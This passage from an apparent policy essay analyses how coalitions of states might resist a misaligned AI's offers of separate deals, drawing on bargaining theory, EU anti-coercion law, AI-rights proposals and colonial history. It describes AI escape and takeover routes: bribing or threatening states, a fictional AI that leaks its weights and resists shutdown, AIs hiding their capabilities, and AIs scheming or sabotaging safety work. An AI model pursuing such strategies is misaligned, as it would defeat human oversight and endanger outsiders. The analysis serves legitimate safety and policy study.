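Secrecy weakens a bond as well. A state that thinks it has an even chance of hiding its deal will treat a bond of 7 as a cost of 3.5. The AI can then buy two signatures for 15. A leader who expects to be out of power before any tribunal reaches a ruling may ignore the bond completely.

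Somebody must also hold the deposits, and an AI could bribe, threaten or hack the holder. Once the AI was free, the holder might be unable to keep the money from the signers. A state that makes a pledge without a deposit, as wartime allies do when they promise not to make a separate peace, risks only its reputation and its partners' goodwill.

### Payments among members

The states could also pay whichever of them is most tempted to sign. Suppose A has refused, B has signed for 8, and the AI now approaches C. If C signs, A will fall from 10 to 2 and B from 18 to 10, so each would pay C up to 8 to refuse. B has already taken the AI's money, but it has as much reason as A to keep the AI under control. To be sure of C's signature, the AI would have to offer more than 24 (8 for C's own loss and 16 to outbid A and B). It gains only 20, so it would not have paid B in the first place.

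This protection could be expensive. An offer of 20 from the AI would leave C with 22 if it signed, so A and B would have to pay C 12 to keep it loyal. They could pay 6 each, which would leave A with 4. The AI would have spent nothing on C, because C would have turned down its offer.

*Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs*, by Rutkowski and Stremitzer, describes a similar danger in lawsuits. If plaintiffs make their demands in turn, one of them, rather than the defendant, can profit by exploiting the others. A fund for coalition members tempted by separate deals would likewise give every member a reason to appear tempted.

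A and B might also fail to raise the money. Each would prefer the other to pay, and neither would pay the whole 12, because each stands to lose only 8. Even if they raised it, C could take the money and sign in secret. Paying C in instalments would reduce that risk if A and B could tell whether C was still loyal.

In Shulman's scenario, the governments most tempted by an AI's offer are those that have fallen behind in AI. The leading powers could make that offer less valuable by sharing some of their technology. They would have to share it with countries they distrust, and do so before the AI approached anyone.

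### A single negotiator

The states might also give one agent sole authority to deal with the AI. An agent acting in their joint interest would hold out for at least 24, as a single government would. Studies of lawsuits again suggest that this can work. *Settlement with Multiple Plaintiffs* (Spier, 2002) considers two plaintiffs suing a defendant who may be unable to pay them both. When the plaintiffs' likely awards at trial are closely correlated, separate negotiations fail. Bargaining together makes the parties and society better off.

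But an agent's interests can differ from those of the people it represents. Erichson and Zipursky, in *Consent Versus Closure*, examine the settlement of mass claims over the painkiller Vioxx. The plaintiffs' lawyers negotiated a package deal whose terms made it unrealistic for any individual claimant to decline, though each had a formal right to do so.

An AI would have a strong reason to corrupt such an agent, because the agent might betray the three states for 1, while the AI would have to pay the states themselves 24. A single agent therefore protects the states only if they can watch it closely and overrule it. If each state can also make its own deal, the AI can bypass the agent.

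Even an honest negotiator will not always keep the AI under control. If the AI gains 30 from its freedom, it can pay the states 24 and still profit. The same is true under equal terms, unanimity or payments among members. These arrangements fully compensate the states for their losses, assuming the AI pays, but they do not protect outsiders whom the AI's release would harm.

The states can push the price above 24 by combining an equal-terms rule with a bond. If the bond is 3, each state wants 11, and the AI has to pay 33. A negotiator could also announce in advance that it will reject anything below, say, 29. Che and Spier consider a similar commitment for plaintiffs and warn that it could be renegotiated. If the AI offered 25, the states would be better off accepting it than keeping their word.

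### Agreeing in advance on what to refuse

Most of these devices need an enforcer. The political scientist Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), describes how citizens might restrain a ruler without one. A ruler who abuses one group can survive if other groups stand aside, and can encourage them to do so by sharing the proceeds with them.

Suppose a ruler takes 4 from one of two groups and gives 1 of it to the other. Each group loses 1 if it resists, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. The favoured group would give up 2 by resisting, the 1 it received and the 1 lost in the fight, so it has reason to resist only if it may need the same help later. If the ruler would take 4 again next time, joint resistance would save the victim a net 3. If the favoured group will get help then only by helping now, it should resist when its chance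 of being the next victim is above two thirds.

Weingast treats this as a coordination problem that groups in different positions find hard to solve spontaneously, since they may disagree about which acts count as abuses. They can solve it by agreeing beforehand, for instance in a constitution, which acts they will all resist, whoever the victim is. A ruler who expects united resistance then has a selfish reason to respect the limits, so the agreement needs no outside enforcer.

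States could draw a similar line for AI, for example by promising never to give an AI control of a data centre that its host government cannot switch off. A clear line would help each state predict what the others will do. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a member should refuse only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its partner will refuse too. A public agreement that raised its confidence from 50 to 80 per cent would therefore lead it to refuse. The agreement would also limit the damage if an AI later cut communications, because each state would already know what the others had promised to do.

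A vague commitment, such as a promise not to make dangerous deals, would let each signer argue that its own deal was safe. An AI could also propose a series of deals that each stopped just short of violating the commitment.

An agreement also cannot enforce itself when a member gains by breaking it even if everyone else keeps it. For example, if the AI approaches the three states in turn and offers B and C slightly more than 8 each, both gain by signing. An agreement is more useful alongside an equal-terms rule. At prices below 8, the outcome is stable if only one state signs and also if all three sign. Agreeing that at most one will sign could steer the states to the first outcome, which is better for them.

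Repeated dealings may not be enough to make resistance reliable. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) study a leader who takes from some people and shares the spoils with others. They show in theory that repetition can have only a limited effect, and test the problem in laboratory experiments.

### Compensation and joint retaliation

States need a different kind of protection against threats. Suppose the three states have made every signature necessary, so the AI would have to pay 24. The AI now threatens to take 3 from any state that refuses. A state that refuses would keep 7 instead of 10, so each will sign for 5. The total falls to 15, which the AI can afford.

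The states could promise to cover the losses of any member that the AI punishes for refusing. If the AI can punish only one of them, the other two can each pay the victim 1.5. Refusing is then worth 10 to the victim again, and it will not sign for less than 8. Oil companies facing demands from Libya made an agreement of this kind in 1971.

The promise is worth much less if the AI can punish all three states at once. Each would lose 3 and have nothing to spare for the others, so the money would have to come from countries beyond the AI's reach. Even if the AI can't punish all three at once, a state that has kept its own 10 may decide not to pay the victim, so the victim would want the money set aside in advance.

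Members could retaliate against the party that made the threat instead of compensating the victim. In *Collective Resilience* (2023), the political scientist Victor Cha proposes this as a response to economic coercion by China. States that China has targeted would promise that if it acted against any one of them, they would together restrict the trade it depends on most. Cha argues that even a lopsided trading relationship gives the weaker side some leverage. The equivalent against an AI would be a joint promise to withhold chips or electricity if it attacked any member.

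Cha has counted more than 600 cases of Chinese economic coercion over 25 years, against 18 countries and 470 companies, according to Financial News (2026). Fear of such treatment can also keep states out of a coalition. In 2022, China's ambassador to New Zealand warned the country not to take for granted a relationship in which China bought nearly a third of its exports, according to CSIS's *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, which sets out Cha's case.

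Other scholars doubt that retaliation is needed or wise. Daniel Drezner, discussing Cha's proposal, observes that most of the countries China has targeted have not majorly changed their geopolitical alignment. Katada (2026) argues that states should protect themselves by diversifying their trade and widening their networks, not by retaliating collectively. Diversification would also help against an AI, because a state with other sources of technology has less to lose by refusing the AI's offer.

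### The European Union's experience

In 2023, the European Union adopted a law that allows a form of joint retaliation. The Anti-Coercion Instrument lets the EU restrict trade and investment from a country that puts undue pressure on its members or their companies. GMF's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument* traces the idea to disputes with the first Trump administration over steel tariffs and a gas pipeline. The immediate cause was China's informal retaliation against Lithuania in 2021 over its ties with Taiwan.

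The EU has been slow to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Fortune (2026) reported that officials raised the possibility during the 2025 tariff dispute with the United States but did not act on it. The EU also prepared tariffs on about $100 billion of American exports, then suspended them after reaching a deal.

In January 2026, President Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that, according to DW, had sent a handful of military representatives to Greenland in solidarity with Denmark. Only six of the eight belong to the EU, so most members would have been retaliating on behalf of others. Associated Press (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron promoted the instrument, but that most of the 27 members were sceptical about using it. Trump later withdrew the threat. The prospect of retaliation may have contributed, but the episode did not test whether the members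 would carry it out.

The voting rule is part of the difficulty. Before the EU can use the instrument, its member governments must decide by qualified majority that coercion is taking place. That normally takes 15 of the 27 members, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A country that wanted to prevent a joint response would need to win over only four members, provided they had slightly more than 35 per cent of the population between them.

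*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, argues that political hesitation stops the EU's process for responding to coercion before governments consider countermeasures. It proposes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control of the response.

Officials are considering a bigger change for a separate tool meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), relaying a report from Brussels, describes a draft under which the Commission could act unless a qualified majority objected. An outside power would then have to win over at least 15 governments to stop it, instead of four. Like any single negotiator, the Commission would also become a more attractive target for pressure.

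France and Germany also want a faster tool against coercion, according to The News International's *France, Germany propose new rapid EU trade response tool* (2026). But Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the constraint is political.

Part of that constraint is that retaliation costs some members more than others. A member that trades heavily with the other side may suffer most from a dispute it didn't start. Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique* calls for stronger financial solidarity, so that members share the cost of reprisals fairly.

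The Commission has begun work on a "solidarity instrument" that would cushion the effects of retaliation and help companies find critical supplies outside China. *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state media article citing Bloomberg, reported in July that the instrument would need funding just as members were arguing over the EU's next long-term budget. Until they agree on the funding, a government that expects retaliation has to guess how much help it would get.

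## The view that separate deals can be harmless or useful

Unanimity rules, bonds and joint retaliation are worthwhile only if separate deals do harm, and some writers think many would be harmless. Forbidding separate deals could even be dangerous, because an AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has more reason to use force.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the fullest case for this view. They start from the fact that an AI is legally the property of the company that built it. The company can shut it down or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. A misaligned AI therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does.

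Some obvious remedies fail. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. People and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it. People could also promise never to switch AIs off, but the AIs would expect them to break that promise because keeping it would benefit AIs at people's expense.

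Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then earn computing time, for example by inventing a vaccine. They use a single sale to show what contracts do. Buyer and seller get 3 each if both do as they agreed, and 1 each if neither does. If only one does, the cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so without a court there is no sale. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, each side gets 2 when only one of them performs. Each side then does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does, so both get 3.

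A court can enforce a sale of this size, although it could not enforce a peace treaty between people and AIs. Once both sides expect a long series of sales, each has something to lose by attacking. The wider conflict then becomes a stag hunt, in which lasting trade and mutual attack are both stable, but both sides do far better with trade.

The stronger the AI, the more it must expect to gain from trade to keep the peace. In the earlier fight over a pot of resources, fighting was worth 0.4 to an AI with an even chance of winning and 0.72 to one with a 90 per cent chance. If each side starts with half the pot, the weaker AI does better to keep its half even without trade, but the stronger one will keep the peace only if it expects future trade to bring it more than 0.22. An AI certain to win a fight that destroyed nothing would have to expect more than 0.5.

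Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it had no reason to trade, though they accept that this could happen. Even an AI that did every job better than people might pay them to maintain its server farms, because its own time would be worth more on other work. This reason to trade would disappear if people could do nothing worth paying for, or if the AI was short of something people need to live, such as energy.

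Each of these trades is a separate deal, and Salib and Goldstein hope for billions of them. Trades that look harmless one at a time can still do harm together. Suppose a million firms can each earn $1,000 by renting computers to an AI. Each rental makes the AI slightly more dangerous, at a cost of $2,000 spread evenly over all the firms. A firm bears only a fifth of a cent of the cost of its own rental, so every firm goes ahead, and each earns $1,000 but loses $2,000 from all the rentals combined.

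Salib and Goldstein foresee that AIs could spend their earnings on weapons, influence or greater intelligence. They would therefore attach duties to an AI's rights to make contracts and own property. The law could stop recognising those rights if the AI used its wealth to become more able to harm people. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs more security than this. It proposes that an AI should own the computers it needs and its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and that these rights should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. People outside the deal might then lose the power to shut down a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights need not have this effect, because principles from human rights law, such as balancing one right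 against another, could still permit a shutdown. But a state that had agreed to shelter the AI might refuse to carry it out.

### An AI that no longer needs people

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Barnett (2024) supports legal rights for AIs in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, and in the discussion below the post he considers what happens when people no longer do. He argues that as AIs come to dominate the economy, it will become easier for them to harm people but also less important to do so. He compares people's future position to that of hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in anyone's way today but would be a serious obstacle if they ran the world's major governments.

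If Barnett is right, a coalition has less to fear when a member signs a separate deal with an AI. The deal might make the AI much stronger, but a much stronger AI would have little reason to attack those outside the deal.

A critic replied that an AI may profit from harming people even when they are not in its way. An AI that wants paperclips can make more of them if it can own property, and perhaps even more if it can also secretly start a pandemic. The critic added that bargaining would not remove the danger, because AIs that stood to gain from people's deaths could demand payment for sparing them, and then demand more. Barnett accepted that such extortion might occur, but he still expected economic growth to leave people better off than if AIs had never existed, with something like a comfortable retirement.

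Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people lose nothing when an AI stops needing them if it can get everything it wants without taking anything they have. But an AI could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The hunter-gatherer comparison also supports this worry, because many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers who simply wanted to use it.

### Paying an AI to confess

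People could also make the first offer. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) propose that an AI company pay a misaligned AI to reveal itself or to help with safety work. Their proposal is for an early AI with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future.

Such an AI has poor alternatives to a deal. More capable AIs will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. It could secretly help a successor take over and hope for a reward, but it can't negotiate with an AI that doesn't exist yet, whereas people can offer it terms now. By making a deal, the company would in effect divide AIs from one another, and the public would benefit.

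An AI cannot enforce a contract, so the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI might demonstrate that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws. The AI could spend some of the money once the company had checked that it had helped, provided the spending did no harm. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

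Both sides could gain from a deal even if they trusted each other very little. Suppose an early AI expects to end up with 0.5 per cent of the world's future resources without a deal, and a more dangerous successor has a 30 per cent chance of taking everything. The early AI's help would cut that chance to 20 per cent, and people promise it 2 per cent of future resources if they stay in control. If it thinks they are only 50 per cent likely to keep the promise, the deal is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 per cent to it, more than the 0.5 per cent it expects otherwise. People who kept the promise would have an 80 per cent chance of holding 98 per cent of future resources, or 78.4 per cent on average, compared with 70 per cent without the deal.

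Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article about the debate in 2026, describes an early test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic, gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. In some cases they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection directly to Fish did. The test gives little reason to think that payment itself would win an AI's cooperation.

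Trust is another obstacle. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that AIs will be wary of such offers because developers have a particular incentive to trick them into revealing misalignment. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that companies mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs they deceive in safety tests. It is also unclear whether a deal with a model in one conversation would bind it in others.

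If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme to have evidence to sell. Salib pointed out that confessing could also be a bad bargain for the AI, since the company might respond by modifying it or keeping it out of use.

### Playing rival AIs against one another

If several misaligned AIs wanted human help, people might be able to make them bid against one another. Mohseni analyses a case in which people can work with only one of the AIs. Bidding raises the human share until the winning AI gains nothing by winning. The share therefore cannot exceed what human help adds to the AI's output, however many AIs bid.

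Suppose an AI working alone can produce 70 per cent of what it could produce with human help. Competition can then raise the human share of resources to 30 per cent. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of them to be as well off as they were before AI, so 30 per cent is three times what they need. But if an AI working alone can produce 95 per cent as much as with human help, competition can raise their share to at most 5 per cent, which is half of what they need.

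Even these shares are based on the assumption that people bargain as one party, without undercutting one another. Mohseni adds that AIs may also bargain as one party if they are copies of the same model or if one developer runs them.

Rival AIs might also unite against people. Barnett's critic argued that AIs with no concern for people could all gain by agreeing to seize what people own and divide it. This might be easier to arrange than a deal with people, since AIs could exchange proposals with each other much faster. But *Against Coercion* argues that AIs would value a legal order partly because it protected them from each other. An AI that helped to strip people of their property would have reason to fear that other AIs might later take its own.

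In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with a misaligned Chinese AI. Neither can seize power alone, so each has reason to stay loyal. After the United States orders its shutdown, Agent-4 releases its weights and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that America wanted to use it to dominate them, and that they can switch it off whenever they like.

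The United States counters by reserving 15 per cent of its AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4, and by threatening trade restrictions on any country that hosts Agent-4. Its closest allies accept. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because they would still depend on the United States. These countries first use Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks, but it soon gains access to military systems, sometimes by hacking and sometimes because governments hand over control.

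The two misaligned AIs then negotiate with a third AI, which serves the United States and its allies. The Chinese AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the Americans and their allies get the rest. Some governments that had relied on the misaligned AIs later fall, having realised too late that the AIs had betrayed them.

The scenario illustrates how such events might unfold but doesn't show that they are likely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found it a little too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things often happen in the exercises the group runs. Competition helps people in the scenario mainly because one of the rivals is on their side. The two misaligned AIs never bid against each other for human partners.

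### Who gains and who loses

Whether a separate deal is harmless depends mostly on how it affects outsiders. One test is whether the signer would still want the deal if it had to compensate them. Suppose a deal brings a state 5 but raises the chance that an AI escapes human control by 1 percentage point, and each of 190 other states would lose 8 if it escaped. Each of them loses 0.08 on average, or 15.2 in total. The deal fails the test because the signer's gain of 5 would not cover their losses.

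Three kinds of deal show how much the effects can differ:

| Deal | Effect on the signer | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A lab pays an AI to confess | Pays money and may have to withdraw a product, but learns of a danger | Gain a warning if the lab shares it; lose if the payment encourages scheming |
| A state sells an AI electricity | Gains money or technology | Lose little if the AI gains no important new ability; lose a great deal if it does |
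| A state gives an AI sanctuary and weapons | Gains protection and an advantage over its rivals, but depends on the AI | Lose the ability to shut the AI down, and face a stronger neighbour |

If an AI confesses to a lab as part of a deal, the confession could help almost everyone. The lab pays the whole cost of the deal but receives only part of the benefit, so labs may make too few of these deals. Other companies and governments would have reason to share the cost. They could insist on seeing the confession, because a lab might otherwise hide it and keep selling the AI.

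The sale of electricity is harder to judge, because its effect depends on what the AI can already get. In the three-state example, the first signature does not harm the outsiders, but the second leaves every state worse off by 8. A regulator that judged each sale separately would approve the first, and the AI would then need only one more signature to become free. States could avoid this by limiting the total electricity the AI can buy from all of them. They could also require each seller to remain able to cut off the supply.

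A deal that gave the AI sanctuary and the signer weapons would hurt outsiders even if the AI never attacked them. Outsiders could no longer shut the AI down, and they would be weaker in any later dispute with the signer. Much of the signer's gain would be its advantage over outsiders, so it could not fully compensate them and still come out well ahead. A coalition has good reason to forbid such deals, even if it encourages confessions and permits some sales of electricity.

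### A small state facing destruction

The hardest case is a small state that expects a stronger neighbour to destroy it and has no offer of protection except from an AI. In the three-state example, each state keeps 10 if the coalition holds, but this state would keep nothing, so it does not share the others' interest in refusing. If the others ask it to refuse, they are asking it to accept its own destruction to keep them safe.

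That does not settle whether the state may accept the deal. Suppose its five million people would all die without the deal, but the deal adds to the risk that the AI kills all eight billion people on Earth. On a simple count of expected deaths, the deal causes more deaths than it prevents if it raises that risk by more than about 1 in 1,600. Few governments could estimate the risk accurately enough to know whether a deal exceeded that threshold.

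Counting lives also leaves out who is responsible for the danger. A state has a strong claim to defend itself against an attacker, but a much weaker one to save itself by endangering people who have done it no harm. The weaker claim is stronger if the countries the state endangers could have protected it with little sacrifice and chose not to. The terms of the deal matter too. A state that accepts help with its air defences and keeps control of the AI's servers does far less wrong than one that gives the AI an army.

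If desperate states were generally excused for making separate deals, an AI would also have a reason to make states desperate. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs because governments in trouble are more willing to hand it power. A coalition could reduce both the pressure to make such deals and the AI's incentive to create that pressure by promising to defend its most vulnerable members before an AI offers to do so.

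## Would an AI keep its promises to its first partners?

A state that accepts an AI's protection has to trust the AI to keep its promise later, when the AI may no longer need that state. If coalition members expect the AI to betray those who sign with it, separate deals lose much of their appeal and the coalition is safer. In the three-state example, each pivotal state wanted twice as large a promise when it saw a 50 per cent chance that the AI wouldn't pay. How much these doubts protect the coalition depends on why an AI would break its promises and whether a doubtful partner has a better option.

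### Why a growing party cannot bind itself

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who know that war is wasteful sometimes fail to find a settlement that both sides would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when each side knows what the other wants and both agree about who is stronger.

In this example, the earlier pot of resources yields 1 unit every year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. The AI has an even chance of winning a war this year and a 90 per cent chance from next year on. The winner keeps the pot for good, so people who fight now can expect 0.4 a year. If they keep the peace, the AI could expect 0.72 a year from fighting later, so it will accept no less, and people can count on at most 0.28. If the AI gave them the whole pot this year to compensate, they would receive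 1 + 5 × 0.28 = 2.4 over six years, the same as they could expect from fighting now. Over any longer period, they would do better to fight now.

Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 0.45 for people and 0.55 for the AI to a war this year, but people could not rely on the AI to keep to it.

Even the 0.28 is generous. In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands and leaves the other just enough to prevent a war, which here would be 0.08 a year. Fighting now is then better over any period of three years or more. Fearon's general condition for an attack by the declining side is

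δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. If it cares about the future almost as much as the present, δ is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to zero, and even a modest rise in the other's strength is enough.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could seize grows from one period to the next by more than peace would save. If both sides in the example are very patient, peace can survive a single jump in the AI's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, but not a larger one. At 75 per cent the AI could get 0.6 by fighting, which leaves people the 0.4 they could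 have had by fighting first.

Fearon stresses that the declining side in this argument fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. An AI's partner could likewise lose most of what it was counting on without any violence, because the AI could ask for new terms.

Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and their refusal led to war. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's that is perhaps more worrying for an AI's partner. If each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight. Instead, the stronger side makes one demand after another, each just small enough that the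 weaker side yields rather than fights.

### From states to AI

Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually severe between people and AIs, because an AI's power could grow quickly and in jumps. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AIs could also speed up AI development. The parties would naturally bargain over an AI's right to improve itself and people's ability to switch it off, but changing either would itself shift the balance of power, so it is hard to see what a stable compromise would look like.

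Goldstein adds two other causes of war. The first is disagreement about who would win. Test scores cannot be converted into odds of victory, there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from, and many people may assume that an AI could never be more than a servant. The second is a lack of *focal points*, the obvious boundaries that enemies recognise without negotiating, such as a river or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Armies spare each other's cities partly because both sides have cities, but an AI might have nothing comparable to lose. A separate deal would have the same problem, because the partner might struggle to say which of the AI's actions broke the deal and what the partner could do in return.

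Goldstein's remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities, increasing trade, and giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. A reader of the paper's introduction objected that it treats people and AIs as two unified parties. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. This answers the objection for AIs but not for people, who would bargain as some 200 governments and many more firms.

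Mohseni models the commitment problem in two periods. People and an AI reach a first agreement, after which people can halt the AI's development and keep what they have. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again when the AI is more capable and less dependent. Suppose the first agreement gives people 40 and the AI 60. A more capable AI could produce 300, but could by then limit people to 10. People who foresee this will halt development and keep their 40, even though both sides would have done better if people got 50 and the AI got 250.

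If the AI could bind itself to the 50, people would have no reason to halt. Mohseni proves that when the AI can make such a promise, people halt only if no later division could make one side better off without hurting the other. But the promise has to restrain an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it, so Mohseni advises building such restraints while people can still halt the AI. The problem would also be solved if the AI cared enough about people. Moderate concern can make things worse, because it improves the first agreement and so gives people more to protect by halting.

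An AI would also have reason to hide how capable it had become, so a partner could fail to notice when it should leave the deal. In a related model, Mohseni finds that if people would halt any highly capable AI, then even a well-meaning one does best to appear weak, provided that hiding takes little enough effort and is likely enough to work.

The people Mohseni describes can halt the AI because they act together, but a single signer often could not. If the AI also runs on servers in other countries, a government that shuts down its own servers loses the benefits of the deal and remains exposed to the danger. The government's bargaining power is greatest before it signs and shrinks each time the AI finds another host.

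### Reasons to sign anyway

The AI can deliver its side of the deal first. In Powell's model, a rising party can credibly offer everything available today, plus whatever share of future benefits it could not take by force. That may be enough for a government that wants a cure for an epidemic or help in a war it is losing. Delivering first also moves some of the risk to the AI, since the government could take the help and then unplug the servers. The partner is still exposed if what it receives depends on the AI, because weapons that run on the AI's software might stop working after a betrayal, whereas a vaccine recipe would still be usable.

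A partner may also fear being left out more than it fears betrayal. Suppose one signature is enough to free the AI. A state gets 10 if nobody signs and 2 if another state signs and it does not. If it signs, it gets 8 if the AI keeps its promise and nothing if the AI breaks it. A state that is sure another will sign should sign too if the AI is more than 25 per cent likely to keep its promise. If the AI is only 50 per cent likely to keep its promise, the state should sign if it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that another state will.

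The state's rivals may be no more trustworthy than the AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems between them add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A government that expects to lose the race would have to compare the AI's promises with the winner's.

Finally, a partner may believe that it is using the AI. It might plan to defeat a neighbour with the AI's help and then shut the AI down. During colonial conquests, many local rulers reasoned in these ways about a small group of newcomers.

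### Cortés and Tlaxcala

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan.

Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* describes Tlaxcala as a confederation of four small republics with about 150,000 people, which the Aztecs had blockaded but never conquered. According to TheCollector, the blockade cut off even salt, and the Aztecs forced the Tlaxcalans into ritual battles to capture prisoners for sacrifice.

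The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first. *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl, Tlaxcala Chief* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces Cortés's account, in which, after several battles, their commander, Xicotencatl, came to him with about fifty leading men and asked for friendship and pardon. Cortés was writing to his king and had good reason to describe an alliance as a submission.

The alliance faced its hardest test in mid-1520, when the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, and the Aztecs offered the Tlaxcalans peace if they would change sides. The Tlaxcalans refused. Mexico News Daily says that accepting would have been the end of Cortés, and that the Tlaxcalans refused mostly because they hated the Aztecs and probably also because they did not trust them to keep their word. Xicotencatl had favoured the offer, and Cortés hanged him the following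 year.

So Tlaxcala chose between two promises, and the one from its old enemy looked worse. By later accounts, its leaders also asked for control of the nearby city of Cholula, a fortress in Tenochtitlan, a share of the spoils and permanent freedom from tribute, and Cortés agreed. No treaty survives, and the fullest lists of his promises come from Tlaxcalans who were petitioning for privileges decades later.

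Kokotajlo puts the force that attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Other estimates of the allies are as low as 30,000, but even then only about one in thirty of the attackers would have been Spanish. The historian Matthew Restall has used such numbers and the allies' own records to argue that the Tlaxcalans and others were pursuing their own political aims. From their point of view, they had recruited useful foreigners for a war against Tenochtitlan and won it, and they could not have known how many more Spaniards would come.

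Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region, breaking their treaties. Spain's treatment of Tlaxcala was more mixed. Tlaxcala never got its fortress or full freedom from tribute. But in 1535 the Crown promised never to hand the province to a private lord, and Tlaxcala kept its own council, under Spanish supervision, until Mexico became independent in 1821.

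Ocon, in *La República de Los Indios*, credits Tlaxcala's autonomy up to 1558 to its prestige as an ally and its leaders' skilful appeals to different colonial authorities. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* describes a painted history that the city government commissioned around 1552 to remind the Crown of Tlaxcala's help. By the 1580s, epidemics had killed most Tlaxcalans, and their leaders were complaining that the Spaniards had broken their promises.

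Other allies got much less than Tlaxcala, so siding with Cortés early was evidently not enough to secure good treatment. The neighbouring city of Huejotzingo also joined him, and in 1560 its council wrote to King Philip II that it had served Spain more willingly than Tlaxcala had. The council complained that officials had nevertheless raised the city's tribute to 14,800 pesos a year and as many measures of maize.

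### Pizarro and the Inca civil war

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as the emperor Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother Huáscar. Pizarro promised Atahualpa peace, then took him hostage at their meeting. Atahualpa paid a roomful of gold and silver to save his life, but the Spaniards executed him in 1533.

Many of Huáscar's supporters saw the Spaniards as a way to defeat Atahualpa's generals. One of them, Manco Inca, became emperor with Pizarro's backing. Pizarro's brothers then imprisoned him and demanded gold, and in 1536 he rebelled. Kokotajlo recounts that Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco. Manco's half-brother Paullu had watched all this and sided with the Spaniards. He received the imperial title and large estates, which he kept until he died in 1549.

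The Huanca, a people of the central highlands whom the Incas had conquered, also joined Pizarro early. They recorded on knotted cords the food, porters and soldiers they had supplied, and presented the accounts to a Spanish court around 1560, hoping to be repaid. A few of their lords won personal privileges, but the Huanca as a whole paid tribute like everyone else.

### The East India Company

Tlaxcala had no experience of Spanish promises when it signed. But Indian rulers in the late eighteenth century had known the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, for generations, and many of them still fought on its side.

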